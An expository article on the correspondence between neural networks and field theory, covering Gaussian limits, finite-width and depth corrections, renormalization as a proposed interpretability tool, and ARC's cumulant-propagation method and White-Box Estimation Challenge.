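# Neural networks as field theories: finite-width effects as interactions, and their use for interpretability

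## The proposal, and why infinitely wide networks are free field theories

A neural network is a function built from many simple units called neurons. Adjustable numbers called weights set how strongly each neuron acts on the next, and training adjusts them until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the procedure that the trained network follows, so interpretability researchers study its internals to explain why it behaves as it does. Field theory is the part of physics that deals with very many interacting quantities at once, such as the values of an electric field at every point in space. A theorem from the 1990s connects the two subjects. A network with random weights and infinitely many neurons in its hidden layer is mathematically a field theory of the simplest kind, one in which nothing interacts. Real networks have finite layers and trained weights, and most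 research on the correspondence examines how far physicists' methods still apply to them.

Interpretability researchers have a practical reason to care about the proposal, because every method they use leaves out most of a network's detail. A large network has billions of weights, and almost any of them can matter in combination with others, but an explanation that mentioned them all would be useless. A sparse autoencoder, for example, rewrites a network's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and drops whatever the dictionary fails to capture. Researchers usually have no reason to believe that the dropped part is harmless on new inputs as well as on those they have tried. Engineers, by contrast, can design a bridge without quantum mechanics, and they know from physics why leaving it out is safe.

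In 2025 Lauren Greenspan, Dmitry Vaintrob and Lucas Teixeira, of the AI safety organisation PIBBSS (now Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt), proposed to borrow that explanation, which is called renormalization. It means removing fine detail from a description step by step, adjusting the description each time so that its large-scale predictions stay the same. They invited physicists to work first on how networks organise information by scale and how to use that to build better feature-finding tools. Safety guarantees and applications to large deployed systems were to come later.

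### Renormalization, implicit and explicit

A textbook example of the procedure uses a long row of magnets, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). The probability of an arrangement is proportional to exp(J × the sum of the products of neighbours), so a larger coupling J makes neighbours more likely to point the same way. We can remove every second magnet by adding up the probabilities of its two positions. The remaining magnets form a row in which only neighbours influence each other, with a new coupling J′ that satisfies tanh J′ = (tanh J)². Repeating this reduces a coupling of 1 to 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11. Any two remaining magnets are exactly as correlated as before, so the shorter row with its weaker coupling is enough to study distant magnets.

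Physicists call the sequence of couplings a flow. A coupling that grows under repeated coarse-graining is relevant, one that shrinks is irrelevant, and one that hardly changes is marginal. The flow in the row of magnets ends at J = 0, a fixed point where the magnets no longer interact. Systems with different small-scale details can flow to the same fixed point and then behave alike on large scales, which physicists call universality. The definition of relevance is attractive for interpretability because a calculation, rather than the analyst's taste, determines whether a detail matters.

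The proposal applies this idea both to what a network does and to the tools used to interpret it. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the current definitions. In implicit renormalization, the network compresses its data into coarser structures during training and use, along scales that come from its architecture and dynamics. The paper's clearest example is the diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages. At high noise only the overall composition of a picture survives, and textures and edges appear as the noise falls, so the noise level acts as the scale. An interpretability tool performs explicit renormalization on the network afterwards. An analyst who clusters neurons, or keeps only the strongest components of some decomposition, has chosen a scale and a rule for discarding whatever lies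 below it. Greenspan and colleagues want the finest detail in the explanation to match the finest detail at which the network has learned any structure.

The two processes call for different approaches. Particle physicists use renormalization to map a space of possible theories and how they turn into one another, and the 2025 proposal recommended this approach for implicit renormalization. Condensed-matter physicists start from a measured material and remove detail until they have a usable description, which is closer to what an interpretability tool has to do.

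Much of this is still analogy. Magnets in a row have obvious neighbours, and removing every second one is an obvious way to coarsen the description. In a language model, "nearby" might refer to adjacent words, related meanings or similar patterns of activation, and a poor choice could make the coarse description more complicated than the original. Physical theories also tend to apply at scales many orders of magnitude apart, and nobody has found such gaps in networks. The direction of the flow is open to dispute. One early objection was that a classifier discards detail as it turns an image into a label, so the flow should run from fine to coarse, not from coarse to fine as proposed. Greenspan replied that both pictures can hold, because a network refines a crude description of its data during training and coarsens each input when it is in use. That is reasonable, but it means that the theory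 does not yet identify a scale to use. Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense. They offer the framework as a source of concrete questions and of ways in which a method can fail.

Many interpretability researchers work on the hypothesis that networks represent most of what they learn linearly, as directions in the space of activations. Greenspan, Vaintrob and Teixeira suggested, as a counterpart, that much of a network's inference and generalisation may be approximately Gaussian, meaning close enough to a theory without interactions that small, calculable corrections can account for the difference. The rest would be strongly non-Gaussian and would need other methods, probably the condensed-matter ones. Gaussian approximations often do well near the end of training and in fine-tuning, when a network changes little, which supports the conjecture.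 Success on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, is weaker evidence because, as Greenspan and Vaintrob pointed out, purely Gaussian methods can also learn that task.

### The limit of infinite width

The sense in which a network can be Gaussian is clearest in the smallest useful case, a network with one hidden layer of n neurons. Neuron i takes the input x, forms a weighted sum w_i·x, and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ. The output adds up the neurons with weights a_i:

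f(x) = (1/√n) × [a₁φ(w₁·x) + a₂φ(w₂·x) + … + aₙφ(wₙ·x)]

Before training, a network's weights are random. Suppose they are independent, each with mean zero and a fixed variance. Each draw of the weights gives a different function f, and no draw is privileged, so Halverson (2024), in *TASI Lectures on Physics for Machine Learning*, treats averages over all the draws as the fundamental quantities. An average over random weights at fixed inputs is called an ensemble average. It differs from an average over inputs for one particular network, and the difference matters when explaining a particular network.

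For a fixed input x, each term in the bracket is a random number. The n terms are independent and follow the same distribution, because no two neurons share a weight. By the central limit theorem, the sum of n such terms, divided by √n, approaches a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution as n grows, provided the terms have mean zero and finite variance. So f(x) becomes Gaussian in this limit even if the weights are not.

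The same argument works for several inputs. When the inputs x₁, …, x_k are fed to the same random network, neuron i contributes a list of k numbers. These numbers depend on one another because they share the weights w_i and a_i, but the lists from different neurons are still independent. By the multivariate version of the theorem, the k outputs become jointly Gaussian. A random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian is a Gaussian process. Radford Neal established this limit for networks in the 1990s, and Halverson explains it by observing that the network is a sum of n independent, identically distributed functions.

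A Gaussian process with mean zero has a single ingredient, the covariance between its values at two inputs. This is the kernel, K(x, x′), the ensemble average of f(x)f(x′). Multiplying out the two sums gives n² products, but those that combine different neurons average to zero, since a_i and a_j are independent with mean zero. The n that remain are all alike, and the factor 1/n cancels their number:

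K(x, x′) = (variance of a) × (average over w of φ(w·x)φ(w·x′))

This formula does not depend on the width n, so the kernel of such a network is the same at every width. The average has a closed form for the common ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Two inputs of equal length at an angle θ have a correlation of [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/π. The correlation is 1 for identical inputs, about 0.32 for perpendicular ones, and 0.5 for inputs about 71 degrees apart.

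Other researchers have since extended Neal's result from one hidden layer to deep fully connected networks, and to convolutional networks as the number of channels grows. Greg Yang then showed that any architecture built from standard parts, including recurrence, normalisation and the attention layers of language models, has a Gaussian limit. Certain kinds of training also preserve this property.

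Halverson, Maiti and Stoner (2020), in *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory*, measured how networks approach the infinite-width limit as their width n grows. For three activation functions and ten widths between 2 and 1,000, they generated ten million random networks and averaged products of two, four and six outputs. The two-output averages matched the kernel at every width, as the formula requires. The four- and six-output averages differed from the Gaussian values, but the difference shrank in proportion to 1/n until it was indistinguishable from sampling noise. The effect of finite width therefore first appears in averages of four outputs. The networks were untrained, with one hidden layer and a single number as input, so the experiment confirms the theorem but has little bearing on language models.

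### The dictionary and Wick's rule

Physicists already knew the Gaussian process under another name, free field theory. A field assigns a number to every point in space, and a field theory is free when it has no interactions. The probability distribution over configurations of the field is then Gaussian. Halverson and colleagues match the terms of the two subjects as follows.

| Infinitely wide network | Free field theory |
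|---|---|
| input x | point in space |
| output f(x) | value of the field at that point |
| kernel K(x, x′) | propagator: how strongly the field at one point is linked to the field at another |
| negative log-probability of a function | action |

The action deserves a closer look, since interactions will enter through it. List the outputs at k inputs as f₁, …, f_k, and let Ξ be the inverse of the k × k table of kernel values. The probability of these outputs is then proportional to exp(−S), with

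S = ½ × (the sum over all i and j of f_i Ξ_ij f_j)

Every term in the action contains exactly two factors of f, and this quadratic form makes the theory free. A term with four factors would be an interaction. For two inputs x and y with K(x,x) = K(y,y) = 1 and K(x,y) = 0.5, as for the ReLU network at 71 degrees, inverting the 2 × 2 table gives S = ⅔ × [f(x)² − f(x)f(y) + f(y)²]. Outputs of 1 and 1 have an action of ⅔, while outputs of 1 and −1 have an action of 2, so the first pair is nearly four times as probable as the second. The kernel thus makes functions more probable if they give similar outputs for similar inputs.

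The match with physics is looser than it looks in the table. In an ordinary free field theory, the action links each point only to its immediate surroundings, through derivatives of the field. A network's inverse kernel can link any two inputs, and Halverson and colleagues note that it need not contain derivatives. So it is already hard to define "nearby" in a network, even in this simplest case.

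With a quadratic action, physicists can compute correlation functions, the averages of products of outputs at several inputs, using Wick's rule. Each correlation function is a sum over every way of splitting the inputs into pairs, and each splitting contributes the product of its pairs' kernel values. Four inputs can be paired in three ways and six in fifteen. An odd number of inputs cannot be fully paired, so those averages are zero.

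For the two inputs above, the average of f(x)²f(y)² involves the list x, x, y, y. One splitting pairs x with x and y with y, and contributes 1 × 1 = 1. The other two pair each x with a y, and contribute 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 each, so the total is 1 + 2(0.25) = 1.5. We can check this directly. Because the outputs are Gaussian with correlation 0.5, f(y) = 0.5 f(x) + √0.75 g, where g is an independent Gaussian of variance 1. The average of f(x)⁴ is 3, so the average of f(x)²f(y)² is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5.

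If the outputs were independent, the average would be 1, and the extra 0.5 comes entirely from the kernel. If the measured average over many random networks were 1.6, the surplus of 0.1 would be a fourth-order cumulant, the part of a correlation function that lower-order correlation functions do not explain. For a Gaussian, every cumulant above the second order is zero. Physicists draw each pairing as a diagram in which a line joins the two points, and interpret the lines as particles that travel past one another without colliding. A nonzero fourth cumulant corresponds to a diagram in which four lines meet.

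The theory is free in the exact sense that, once the kernel is known, the average of any product of outputs follows by pairing. The kernel also determines the response to data. For example, among random networks whose output at x is 1, the output at y is Gaussian with mean 0.5 and variance 0.75, both computed from the kernel. Learning from an example in this setting means conditioning on it, and the kernel, which is fixed before any data arrives, determines how much each example affects predictions at other inputs. The fixed kernel is also a serious limitation, because a network whose kernel never changes cannot form new internal features to suit its task.

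### The programme in 2026

That limitation has shaped how the proposal developed. PrincInt hired a group of affiliated researchers to try out different directions and began a series of workshops with physicists. *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability*, an account of the second workshop, held in April 2026, describes a broader agenda called Physics-Informed Ambitious Mechanistic Interpretability (PIAMI). Zohar Ringel's talk on learning dynamics and Ben Gerraty's on a toy model still dealt with renormalization. The workshop also covered spin glasses, scaling laws and networks designed to be readable from the start.

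In July, PrincInt's *Introducing PIRAMID* announced an internal research division with three teams. Vaintrob leads the team on learning theory, Andrew Mack leads the team on interpretability tools, and Ari Brill leads the team on synthetic datasets, whose known structure lets researchers check whether a theory or tool has found the right answer. The UK AI Security Institute, the Long-Term Future Fund and Coefficient Giving fund the division. PrincInt says it changed emphasis because the older large-width methods could not explain how deep networks build complex behaviour out of simpler parts.

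The main theoretical language is now mean-field theory, a large-width description in which each neuron responds to the combined effect of all the others and features can still be learned. Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan have begun to explain it to interpretability researchers in *Mean Field Sequence*. The Gaussian limit still has a smaller role. PIRAMID, in its progress report, calls infinite-width theory an "intuition pump" for many of its projects, which start from the solvable case and gradually add the difficulties it leaves out.

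## How finite width adds interactions

A network with finitely many neurons is only approximately Gaussian, and for one hidden layer we can calculate the discrepancy in a few lines. For a single input x, neuron i has activation s_i = φ(w_i·x), and the network's output is f = (1/√n) Σ_i a_i s_i.

Let the output weights a_i be independent Gaussians with variance σ². If we hold the activations fixed and redraw only the output weights, f is exactly Gaussian, because a weighted sum of Gaussians is Gaussian. Its variance is

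V = (σ²/n) × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The activations are random too, so V differs from one network to the next. Across the ensemble, f follows a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. This mixture has heavier tails than a single Gaussian with the same overall variance. As n grows, V approaches its average and the mixture becomes a single Gaussian.

The fourth cumulant measures how much V varies. A Gaussian with variance V has an average f⁴ of 3V², whereas Wick's rule predicts 3 × (the average of V)². The difference is three times the variance of V. Since V averages n independent terms, this gives

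fourth cumulant = 3σ⁴ Var(s²)/n

For a ReLU network without biases, suppose w·x is a standard Gaussian. Half of the activations are then zero, s² has mean 1/2 and variance 5/4, and the kernel is σ²/2. Dividing the fourth cumulant by the square of the kernel gives an excess kurtosis of 15/n. Excess kurtosis is a standard measure of heavy tails and is zero for a Gaussian. With 100 neurons it is 0.15, so the average of f⁴ is 3.15 times the squared variance instead of 3 times.

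*Neural network field theories* (Demirtas, Halverson and colleagues, 2024) gives the cumulant for any four inputs to a ReLU network that takes a single number. The formula reduces to 15/n when the inputs coincide, but it can also be negative. For two copies of a positive input and two of a negative one, the cumulant divided by the product of the two variances is −1/n. Each neuron in this network is active only for positive inputs or only for negative ones. A network with many neurons for positive inputs therefore has few for negative inputs, so large outputs on one side tend to go with small outputs on the other.

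### A quartic term in the action

Heavier tails make large outputs more probable than under the Gaussian, so the action must rise more slowly at large f. Random networks produce f and −f equally often, so the action contains no odd powers of f. The simplest correction is a term λf⁴, where λ is the coupling.

Physicists calculate its effect with Feynman diagrams. For the average of f⁴ at one input, draw four external points and one vertex with four loose ends, which represents the new term. Then join the eight ends in pairs in every possible way, as in Wick's rule. Each line again contributes its kernel value, and the vertex contributes −λ. There are 105 pairings:

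- In 9 of them the vertex connects only to itself. These cancel once the probabilities add up to 1.
- In 72, two external points join each other directly, and the other two attach to the vertex, whose spare ends form a loop. These change the variance.
- In the remaining 24, every external point connects to the vertex. These produce the fourth cumulant.

With the kernel set to 1, the fourth cumulant is therefore −24λ. When the four external points are different inputs, the vertex can be at any point y in input space, so the diagram becomes −24λ times the integral over y of K(x₁, y)K(x₂, y)K(x₃, y)K(x₄, y).

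A positive fourth cumulant thus requires a negative coupling. For the ReLU network with 100 neurons, λ is −0.15/24 = −0.00625. The quadratic term must also grow slightly to keep the variance at 1, and the action becomes

S ≈ 0.5375 f² − 0.00625 f⁴

Demirtas and colleagues derive the general version of this formula from the Edgeworth expansion, a statistical method for reconstructing a distribution from its cumulants. They illustrate it with a sum of N numbers drawn uniformly between −½ and ½, divided by √N. The result has thinner tails than a Gaussian, and its quartic coupling, 36/(5N), is positive, the opposite sign from the previous case.

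Because the quartic term is negative, the approximate action starts to fall beyond about 6.6 standard deviations, and taken literally it would make enormous outputs the most probable. The exact action keeps rising, because a mixture of Gaussians centred on zero always becomes less probable away from zero, so higher-order terms must make up the difference. The quartic action is therefore usable only for moderate outputs, where the correction is small. The formula that Halverson and colleagues use to extract λ from simulations gives a negative value for a positive cumulant, but they leave out the minus sign when they fit couplings by computer. The fitted constant couplings in their table are therefore positive, and every fitted value needs its sign reversed before it goes into the action.

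One coupling is enough at this order because higher cumulants shrink faster. The sixth falls as 1/n², the eighth as 1/n³, and so on. In the ReLU example, Wick's rule gives an average f⁶ of 15. The quartic coupling adds 15 × 0.15, because there are fifteen ways to choose which four of the six factors interact. The total is 17.25, close to the exact value of 17.32. Physicists call this approach effective field theory. They write down the simplest terms that the symmetries allow, measure the couplings in one experiment and use them to predict the results of others.

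### Tests on simulated networks

Halverson and colleagues tried the method on the simulated networks in which they had measured the 1/n falloff. The three architectures use ReLU, the error function (a smooth S-shaped curve) and a normalised exponential, and they call the last one Gauss-net. They fitted λ to averages of four outputs, then used it to predict averages of six outputs at the same width, which was 20 for ReLU, 5 for the error function and 1,000 for Gauss-net. The widths differ because the deviation depends heavily on the activation function. The error-function network and Gauss-net also add a random Gaussian constant to their output, which lowers the excess kurtosis by raising the variance but not the fourth cumulant. The excess kurtosis in the experiment is about 0.17/n for the error function, 15/n for ReLU and 40/n for Gauss-net.

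The Gaussian prediction for six outputs fell short in all three cases, and the quartic term closed most or all of the gap. A constant coupling fitted on one set of inputs predicted the fourth cumulant on another to within 0.03 per cent on average. Allowing the coupling to vary with the square of the input improved all three fits, though only marginally for Gauss-net. A term linking two different inputs improved the fit only for the ReLU network.

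These results confirm the arithmetic of the cumulants at what is effectively one input, but they are weak evidence about how the interaction varies across inputs. Halverson and colleagues say they chose inputs for which corrections at a single point work well. For Gauss-net, all six inputs lay between −0.01 and 0.01, where the outputs at any two inputs have a correlation above 0.999. The ReLU inputs ranged from 0.2 to 1.2, but a ReLU network with a one-dimensional input and no biases satisfies f(x) = x f(1) for every positive x, so its six outputs are multiples of one random number. In each case, the second set of inputs was a rescaled copy of the first.

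The same problem affects a conjecture in the paper. Halverson and colleagues use a principle from particle physics to argue that the coupling should be constant across inputs if the kernel does not change when all inputs shift by the same amount. Of the three networks, only Gauss-net has this symmetry, yet all three gave nearly constant couplings. The method should also work for trained networks that remain close to a Gaussian process, but the experiments used only untrained networks.

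Halverson and colleagues also calculated how the coupling λ changes under renormalization. The integral over the position of the vertex covers all possible inputs, and for ReLU it is infinite because the kernel grows with the size of the input. They therefore restrict it to inputs between −Λ and Λ, where Λ is the cutoff. The choice of Λ is arbitrary, so λ has to change with it to keep predictions the same. With d input dimensions, the integral grows as Λ to the power d + 4, and λ shrinks at the same rate. For d = 1, doubling the cutoff divides λ by 32. A sixth-order coupling would shrink even faster, which is another reason to leave it out. Both couplings are irrelevant in the renormalization sense, meaning that they shrink as Λ grows, but they keep λ because the theory would be Gaussian without it.

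In simulations with one, two and three input dimensions, λ fell with the predicted slopes as Λ increased. But λ was calculated by dividing a measured cumulant, which does not depend on Λ, by an integral that does, so almost any measured value would have produced the same slopes.

### Interactions between distant inputs

A more basic objection is that the quartic term generally doesn't have the form λf(x)⁴. That interaction is local, meaning that all four factors are evaluated at the same input. Locality keeps effective field theory simple because the coupling is a single number, or at most a function of x. Demirtas and colleagues show that the leading 1/n interaction is generally non-local, with a coupling that depends on four separate inputs. They calculate this coupling by applying the inverse kernel to each of the four arguments of the fourth cumulant.

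Networks behave this way because each neuron acts across the whole input space. One example in *Neural network field theories* uses neurons that compute the cosine of a weighted input plus a random phase. Its kernel fades to zero as two inputs x and y move apart, so outputs at distant inputs are independent in the infinite-width limit, but not at finite width. The fourth cumulant of f(x), f(x), f(y) and f(y), relative to the squared variance, is 1.5/n when x and y coincide and approaches 2/n when they are far apart. For distant inputs, the products of the neurons' activations at x and y average to zero over the ensemble, but in any one network of n neurons their average differs from zero by roughly 1/√n. The square of that difference contributes a term of order 1/n to the cumulant however far apart the inputs are, whereas in most physical theories interactions weaken as points separate.

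Demirtas and colleagues reply that finite width is only one way to depart from the Gaussian limit. The central limit theorem also requires independent terms, so dependence among the weights can create interactions even with infinitely many neurons. In their simple example, a parameter α controls how the activations share a random component. Averaging over more neurons cannot remove this shared component. At α = 0.1, the excess kurtosis is about 0.72 at infinite width, roughly what a ReLU layer with 21 neurons would have.

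The interaction can be exactly local if the weights depend on each other in the right way. Demirtas and colleagues start from an infinitely wide cosine network whose kernel matches that of a standard free field. They then multiply the probability of each set of weights by exp(−(λ/4!) ∫ f(x)⁴ dx), with f written in terms of the weights. This factor makes weights less probable if they jointly produce large outputs, so the weights are no longer independent. The result is φ⁴ theory, the standard first example of an interacting field theory.

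This shows that neural networks can have local interactions, but it is much less helpful for understanding existing networks. Nobody initialises networks in this way, and Demirtas and colleagues do not know whether such weights are easy to sample. Training makes weights depend on one another, but there is no obvious reason for it to produce this particular dependence. Without independence, if α alone controls the departure from the Gaussian, cumulants of every order are generally proportional to α, so there is no longer any reason to stop at the quartic term. An expansion in 1/n, by contrast, has only one leading interaction, but it is non-local.

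### Why depth matters as much as width

The calculations so far concern one hidden layer. Sho Yaida extended them to deep networks in 2020, then developed them further with Daniel Roberts and Boris Hanin in their book *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022). They work through the network one layer at a time. Once the activations in one layer are fixed, the weighted sums entering the neurons of the next are independent Gaussians with a common variance V, as for the output above. The only difference is that V also depends on the random variation in all earlier layers.

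The average of V should not change much from layer to layer, or signals will explode or vanish in a deep network. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin choose the variance of the weights to prevent this, which they call tuning to criticality. For ReLU the right variance is 2/n. If we set the average of V to 1, the recursion for its variance is then, to leading order in 1/n,

Var(V) in the next layer = Var(V) in this layer + 5/n

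Each layer adds 5/n because it averages over only n neurons. After L hidden layers the total is 5L/n, and the excess kurtosis is three times as large, 15L/n. (Hanin (2024), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, has 5L/n because he divides the fourth cumulant by 3.)

We can check the estimate, because a ReLU network without biases has an exact solution at a single input. Scaling up the input to a ReLU layer scales up its output by the same factor. Each layer therefore multiplies V by an independent random number with mean 1 and variance 5/n, and the excess kurtosis is exactly 3 × [(1 + 5/n)^L − 1]. For layers of 256 neurons the two formulas give:

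| Hidden layers L | Estimate 15L/n | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 32 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 256 | 15 | about 420 |

The expansion parameter is thus L/n, so a wide network is not necessarily close to Gaussian. A network with 32 layers of 256 neurons is about as far from Gaussian, measured by kurtosis, as one with a single layer of six neurons. For the 32-layer network, the leading correction misses more than a quarter of the deviation. For a network with 100 layers of 10,000 neurons, the estimated excess kurtosis is only 0.15.

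According to Hanin, when depth and width grow together at a fixed ratio, the output at one input approaches a Gaussian variable multiplied by a log-normal factor (one whose logarithm is Gaussian). When depth equals width, the median of that factor is about 0.29, although its mean square is 1. A few networks with very large outputs then dominate the ensemble average, so it describes a typical network poorly.

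Neurons in the same layer are also no longer independent, because they share V. If one neuron has received an unusually large input, the others are more likely to have received one too. Hanin finds that the correlation between the squares of two neurons' inputs also grows in proportion to L/n, to leading order.

Yaida and the book derived these results with the level of rigor usual in theoretical physics. Hanin proved many of them and extended them to higher cumulants for fully connected networks with Gaussian weights and a broad class of activation functions. At any fixed depth, odd cumulants vanish and the cumulant of even order k is at most of order 1/n^(k/2 − 1). The same bound applies to derivatives of the output with respect to the input. He also proved that, to leading order in 1/n, the cumulants up to a given order in one layer determine those up to the same order in the next.

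This hierarchy makes the calculation manageable because one can calculate the fourth cumulant at every layer without knowing the sixth. In many physical systems, the equation for each correlation function contains the next higher one, so physicists have to cut off an endless list of equations by assumption. Hanin worked out the recursions explicitly for the fourth, sixth and eighth cumulants at a single input. For ReLU and for tanh, an S-shaped activation function, these cumulants grow as L/n, (L/n)² and (L/n)³ relative to the matching powers of the variance. He conjectures that the pattern continues for all orders. His theorems apply to networks at initialisation.

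### Two different flows

The layer-by-layer recursion resembles renormalization, since the distribution at each layer follows from the one before. A network tuned to criticality also has an approximate fixed point, in the sense that its kernel at a single input hardly changes with depth. But in renormalization as physicists define it, the couplings change so that predictions stay the same. Halverson and colleagues' flow over the cutoff Λ has this property, because only the description of the network changes. In the flow over depth, the distribution itself changes, with a larger fourth cumulant after 32 layers than after four.

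Halverson and colleagues call the similarity between depth and renormalization a "spiritual resemblance". They point out that each layer's action depends on that layer's width and on the activation functions before it, so more than the couplings can change from one layer to the next. Giving all hidden layers the same width and activation function would make the analogy closer.

Greenspan and colleagues want renormalization to separate the coarse structure a network has learned from the fine detail an explanation can omit. Neither flow does this yet. The cutoff Λ limits the size of the inputs. For images, Halverson and colleagues compare it to a limit on how bright or dark a pixel can be, which has no direct connection with fine or coarse features. Depth does erase distinctions between inputs. In an infinitely wide ReLU network tuned to criticality, the correlation between the outputs for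 any two inputs of equal length approaches 1 with depth L, and the gap shrinks as 1/L². But random weights erase these distinctions without regard to any task, so this flow does not show which of them matter.

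## Predicting what one given network does from its weights

The calculations so far fix the inputs and average over random weights. An interpretability researcher usually has one network with known weights and wants to know how it behaves over many inputs. Physicists call an average over the weights "annealed" and an average with the weights frozen "quenched", and the two can give quite different answers.

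The one-hidden-layer ReLU network from the previous sections shows the difference. Averaged over random weights, its output f(x) is zero at every input, because each output weight a_i is as likely to be positive as negative. Now freeze the weights and draw every coordinate of x from a standard Gaussian. Each w_i·x is then exactly Gaussian, with a standard deviation equal to the length |w_i|, and its average after the ReLU is 0.399|w_i|. The average output of this particular network is therefore

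(0.399/√n) × (a₁|w₁| + a₂|w₂| + … + aₙ|wₙ|)

This is generally not zero, and it can be computed directly from the weights. With a second hidden layer, the inputs to the neurons are no longer exactly Gaussian, so the formula fails.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to deeper networks. The paper comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment. Its method, cumulant propagation, estimates, layer by layer, how activations vary over random inputs, without running the network on any of them. Like the finite-width calculations, it expands around a Gaussian, but for one network at a time. Wu and colleagues cite the wide-network literature and use diagrams from statistical physics, but they present the method as an estimation algorithm,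 not field theory.

### Propagating cumulants through the layers

The networks are fully connected, with L hidden layers of n neurons and random weights of variance 2/n. The task is to estimate the average of each output over Gaussian inputs. The same algorithm can estimate the average loss, because it can treat a loss function applied to the output as one more activation function.

A Gaussian is a reasonable starting point because each neuron after the first hidden layer sums n activations that are nearly uncorrelated over the inputs. Two neurons in the same layer typically have a covariance of about 1/√n.

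The algorithm starts from the cumulants of the input, where the covariance matrix is the identity and all other cumulants are zero. Multiplying by a weight matrix W then changes the cumulants in an exactly known way. The mean μ becomes Wμ, the covariance Σ becomes WΣWᵀ, and the third cumulant, a table with n³ entries, is multiplied by W along each of its three indices.

The activation function is harder. The algorithm expands it in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with each other under a Gaussian. For a variable z with mean 0 and variance 1, the averages of the third and fourth polynomials, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3, are exactly the third and fourth cumulants. The algorithm can therefore use the expansion to compute the cumulants after the activation function from those before it. It keeps cumulants up to order K and drops the rest. With K = 2 it treats every layer as jointly Gaussian,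 and K = 3 is the lowest order at which it tracks departures from a Gaussian through the network.

Suppose the weighted sum z entering a neuron has mean 0 and variance 1. If z is Gaussian, the mean ReLU output is 1/√(2π), or 0.399. A fourth cumulant κ₄ changes this by

(κ₄/24) × (Gaussian average of ReLU(z) × (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)) = −0.399 κ₄/24

Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, measured a median fourth cumulant of 0.37 in the last layer of networks with 32 hidden layers of 256 neurons. That lowers the mean output by about 0.006, to 0.393, because the mean ReLU output for a symmetric z is half the average of |z|, and heavier tails at the same variance reduce that average. A third cumulant has no effect here because z has mean zero. If the mean were 0.5, a third cumulant of 0.43, the median size in Pepper's networks, would lower the output by about 0.013. These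 corrections are small, but random sampling needs about 9,000 inputs to reduce its typical error to 0.006.

Cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once need special care. If two Gaussian sums have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance c, the covariance of their ReLU outputs is

c/4 + c²/(4π) + c⁴/(48π) + …

For different neurons at width 256, c is around 0.06, and the first term alone is accurate to about 2 per cent. For a neuron paired with itself, c is 1, and the first term gives a variance of 0.25 instead of the true 0.34. Widening the network does not reduce this error. Wu and colleagues avoid this error by also expanding powers of the activation function, which gives the Gaussian variance exactly. When K is odd, they also track one number that summarises the cumulants of order K + 1 in which every neuron appears in pairs. When they removed both corrections, the error no longer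 fell as the networks got wider.

### How it compares with sampling

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on N random inputs, which gives a mean squared error of 1/N times the variance of the output. Wu and colleagues prove that cumulant propagation can reach the same accuracy with about n times less computation. The theorem assumes a fixed number of hidden layers, polynomial activation functions, and a target mean squared error of order 1/n² or smaller, but no smaller than some fixed power of 1/n. It covers the average error over random weights as n grows, so it doesn't guarantee the accuracy for any particular network.

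Covariance propagation, the case K = 2, shows roughly where the factor comes from. Multiplying the covariance matrices takes about as much compute as running the network on n inputs. The method's mean squared error falls as 1/n², and sampling would need about n² inputs to match that.

The experiments used ReLU, which the theorem does not cover. At width 256, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling once K reached 4. In narrow networks, raising K could make the estimate worse. The comparison counts arithmetic operations. In running time, the unoptimised code was often slower than sampling.

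The method's main weakness is that its error grows with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, relative to the output variance, is at most c_K(L/n)^K, where c_K depends only on K. Their measurements at width 256 roughly follow the predicted growth with L. The ratio L/n also controlled the finite-width corrections in the previous section, though those described an average over weights. The error of sampling, relative to the output variance, does not grow with depth.

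The results on rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a small probability. They gave sampling about as much computation as their K = 3 algorithm used, enough for 5,695 inputs. For probabilities well below 1 in 5,695, a sample of that size usually contains no events, and sampling does worse than a guess of zero. Cumulant propagation still had a relative error under 30 per cent at a probability of around two in a million. If a network behaves dangerously only on very rare inputs, ordinary training may never include one, but training against an estimate like this could still penalise the behaviour.

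### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd turned the problem into a public contest. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC acknowledged that existing methods break down as depth grows, and predicted that the best possible algorithms would not use sampling. Contestants could use any method. Phase 1 used networks with 32 hidden layers of 256 neurons and allowed computation equivalent to about 65,000 runs of the network.

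The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Many contestants used quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling does. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) describes a refined form of cumulant propagation with fitted coefficients that still had about eight times the error of quasi-Monte Carlo on the same networks.

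Pepper entered a sampling-free method that combined cumulant propagation with learned corrections. Its mean squared error was 1.6×10⁻⁵, against 3.8×10⁻⁶ for quasi-Monte Carlo with equal computation. When Pepper supplied every neuron's true third and fourth cumulants to a simpler version, its error fell from 1.1×10⁻⁴ to 2.1×10⁻⁷, far below that of sampling. So the formula in the worked example remains accurate at depth 32, and the difficulty is obtaining the cumulants. Propagating the full table of third cumulants would have taken 1.4 to 3.4 times the entire compute budget. Pepper's substitute needed less computation but captured only about half of the variation in the entries it was meant to reproduce.

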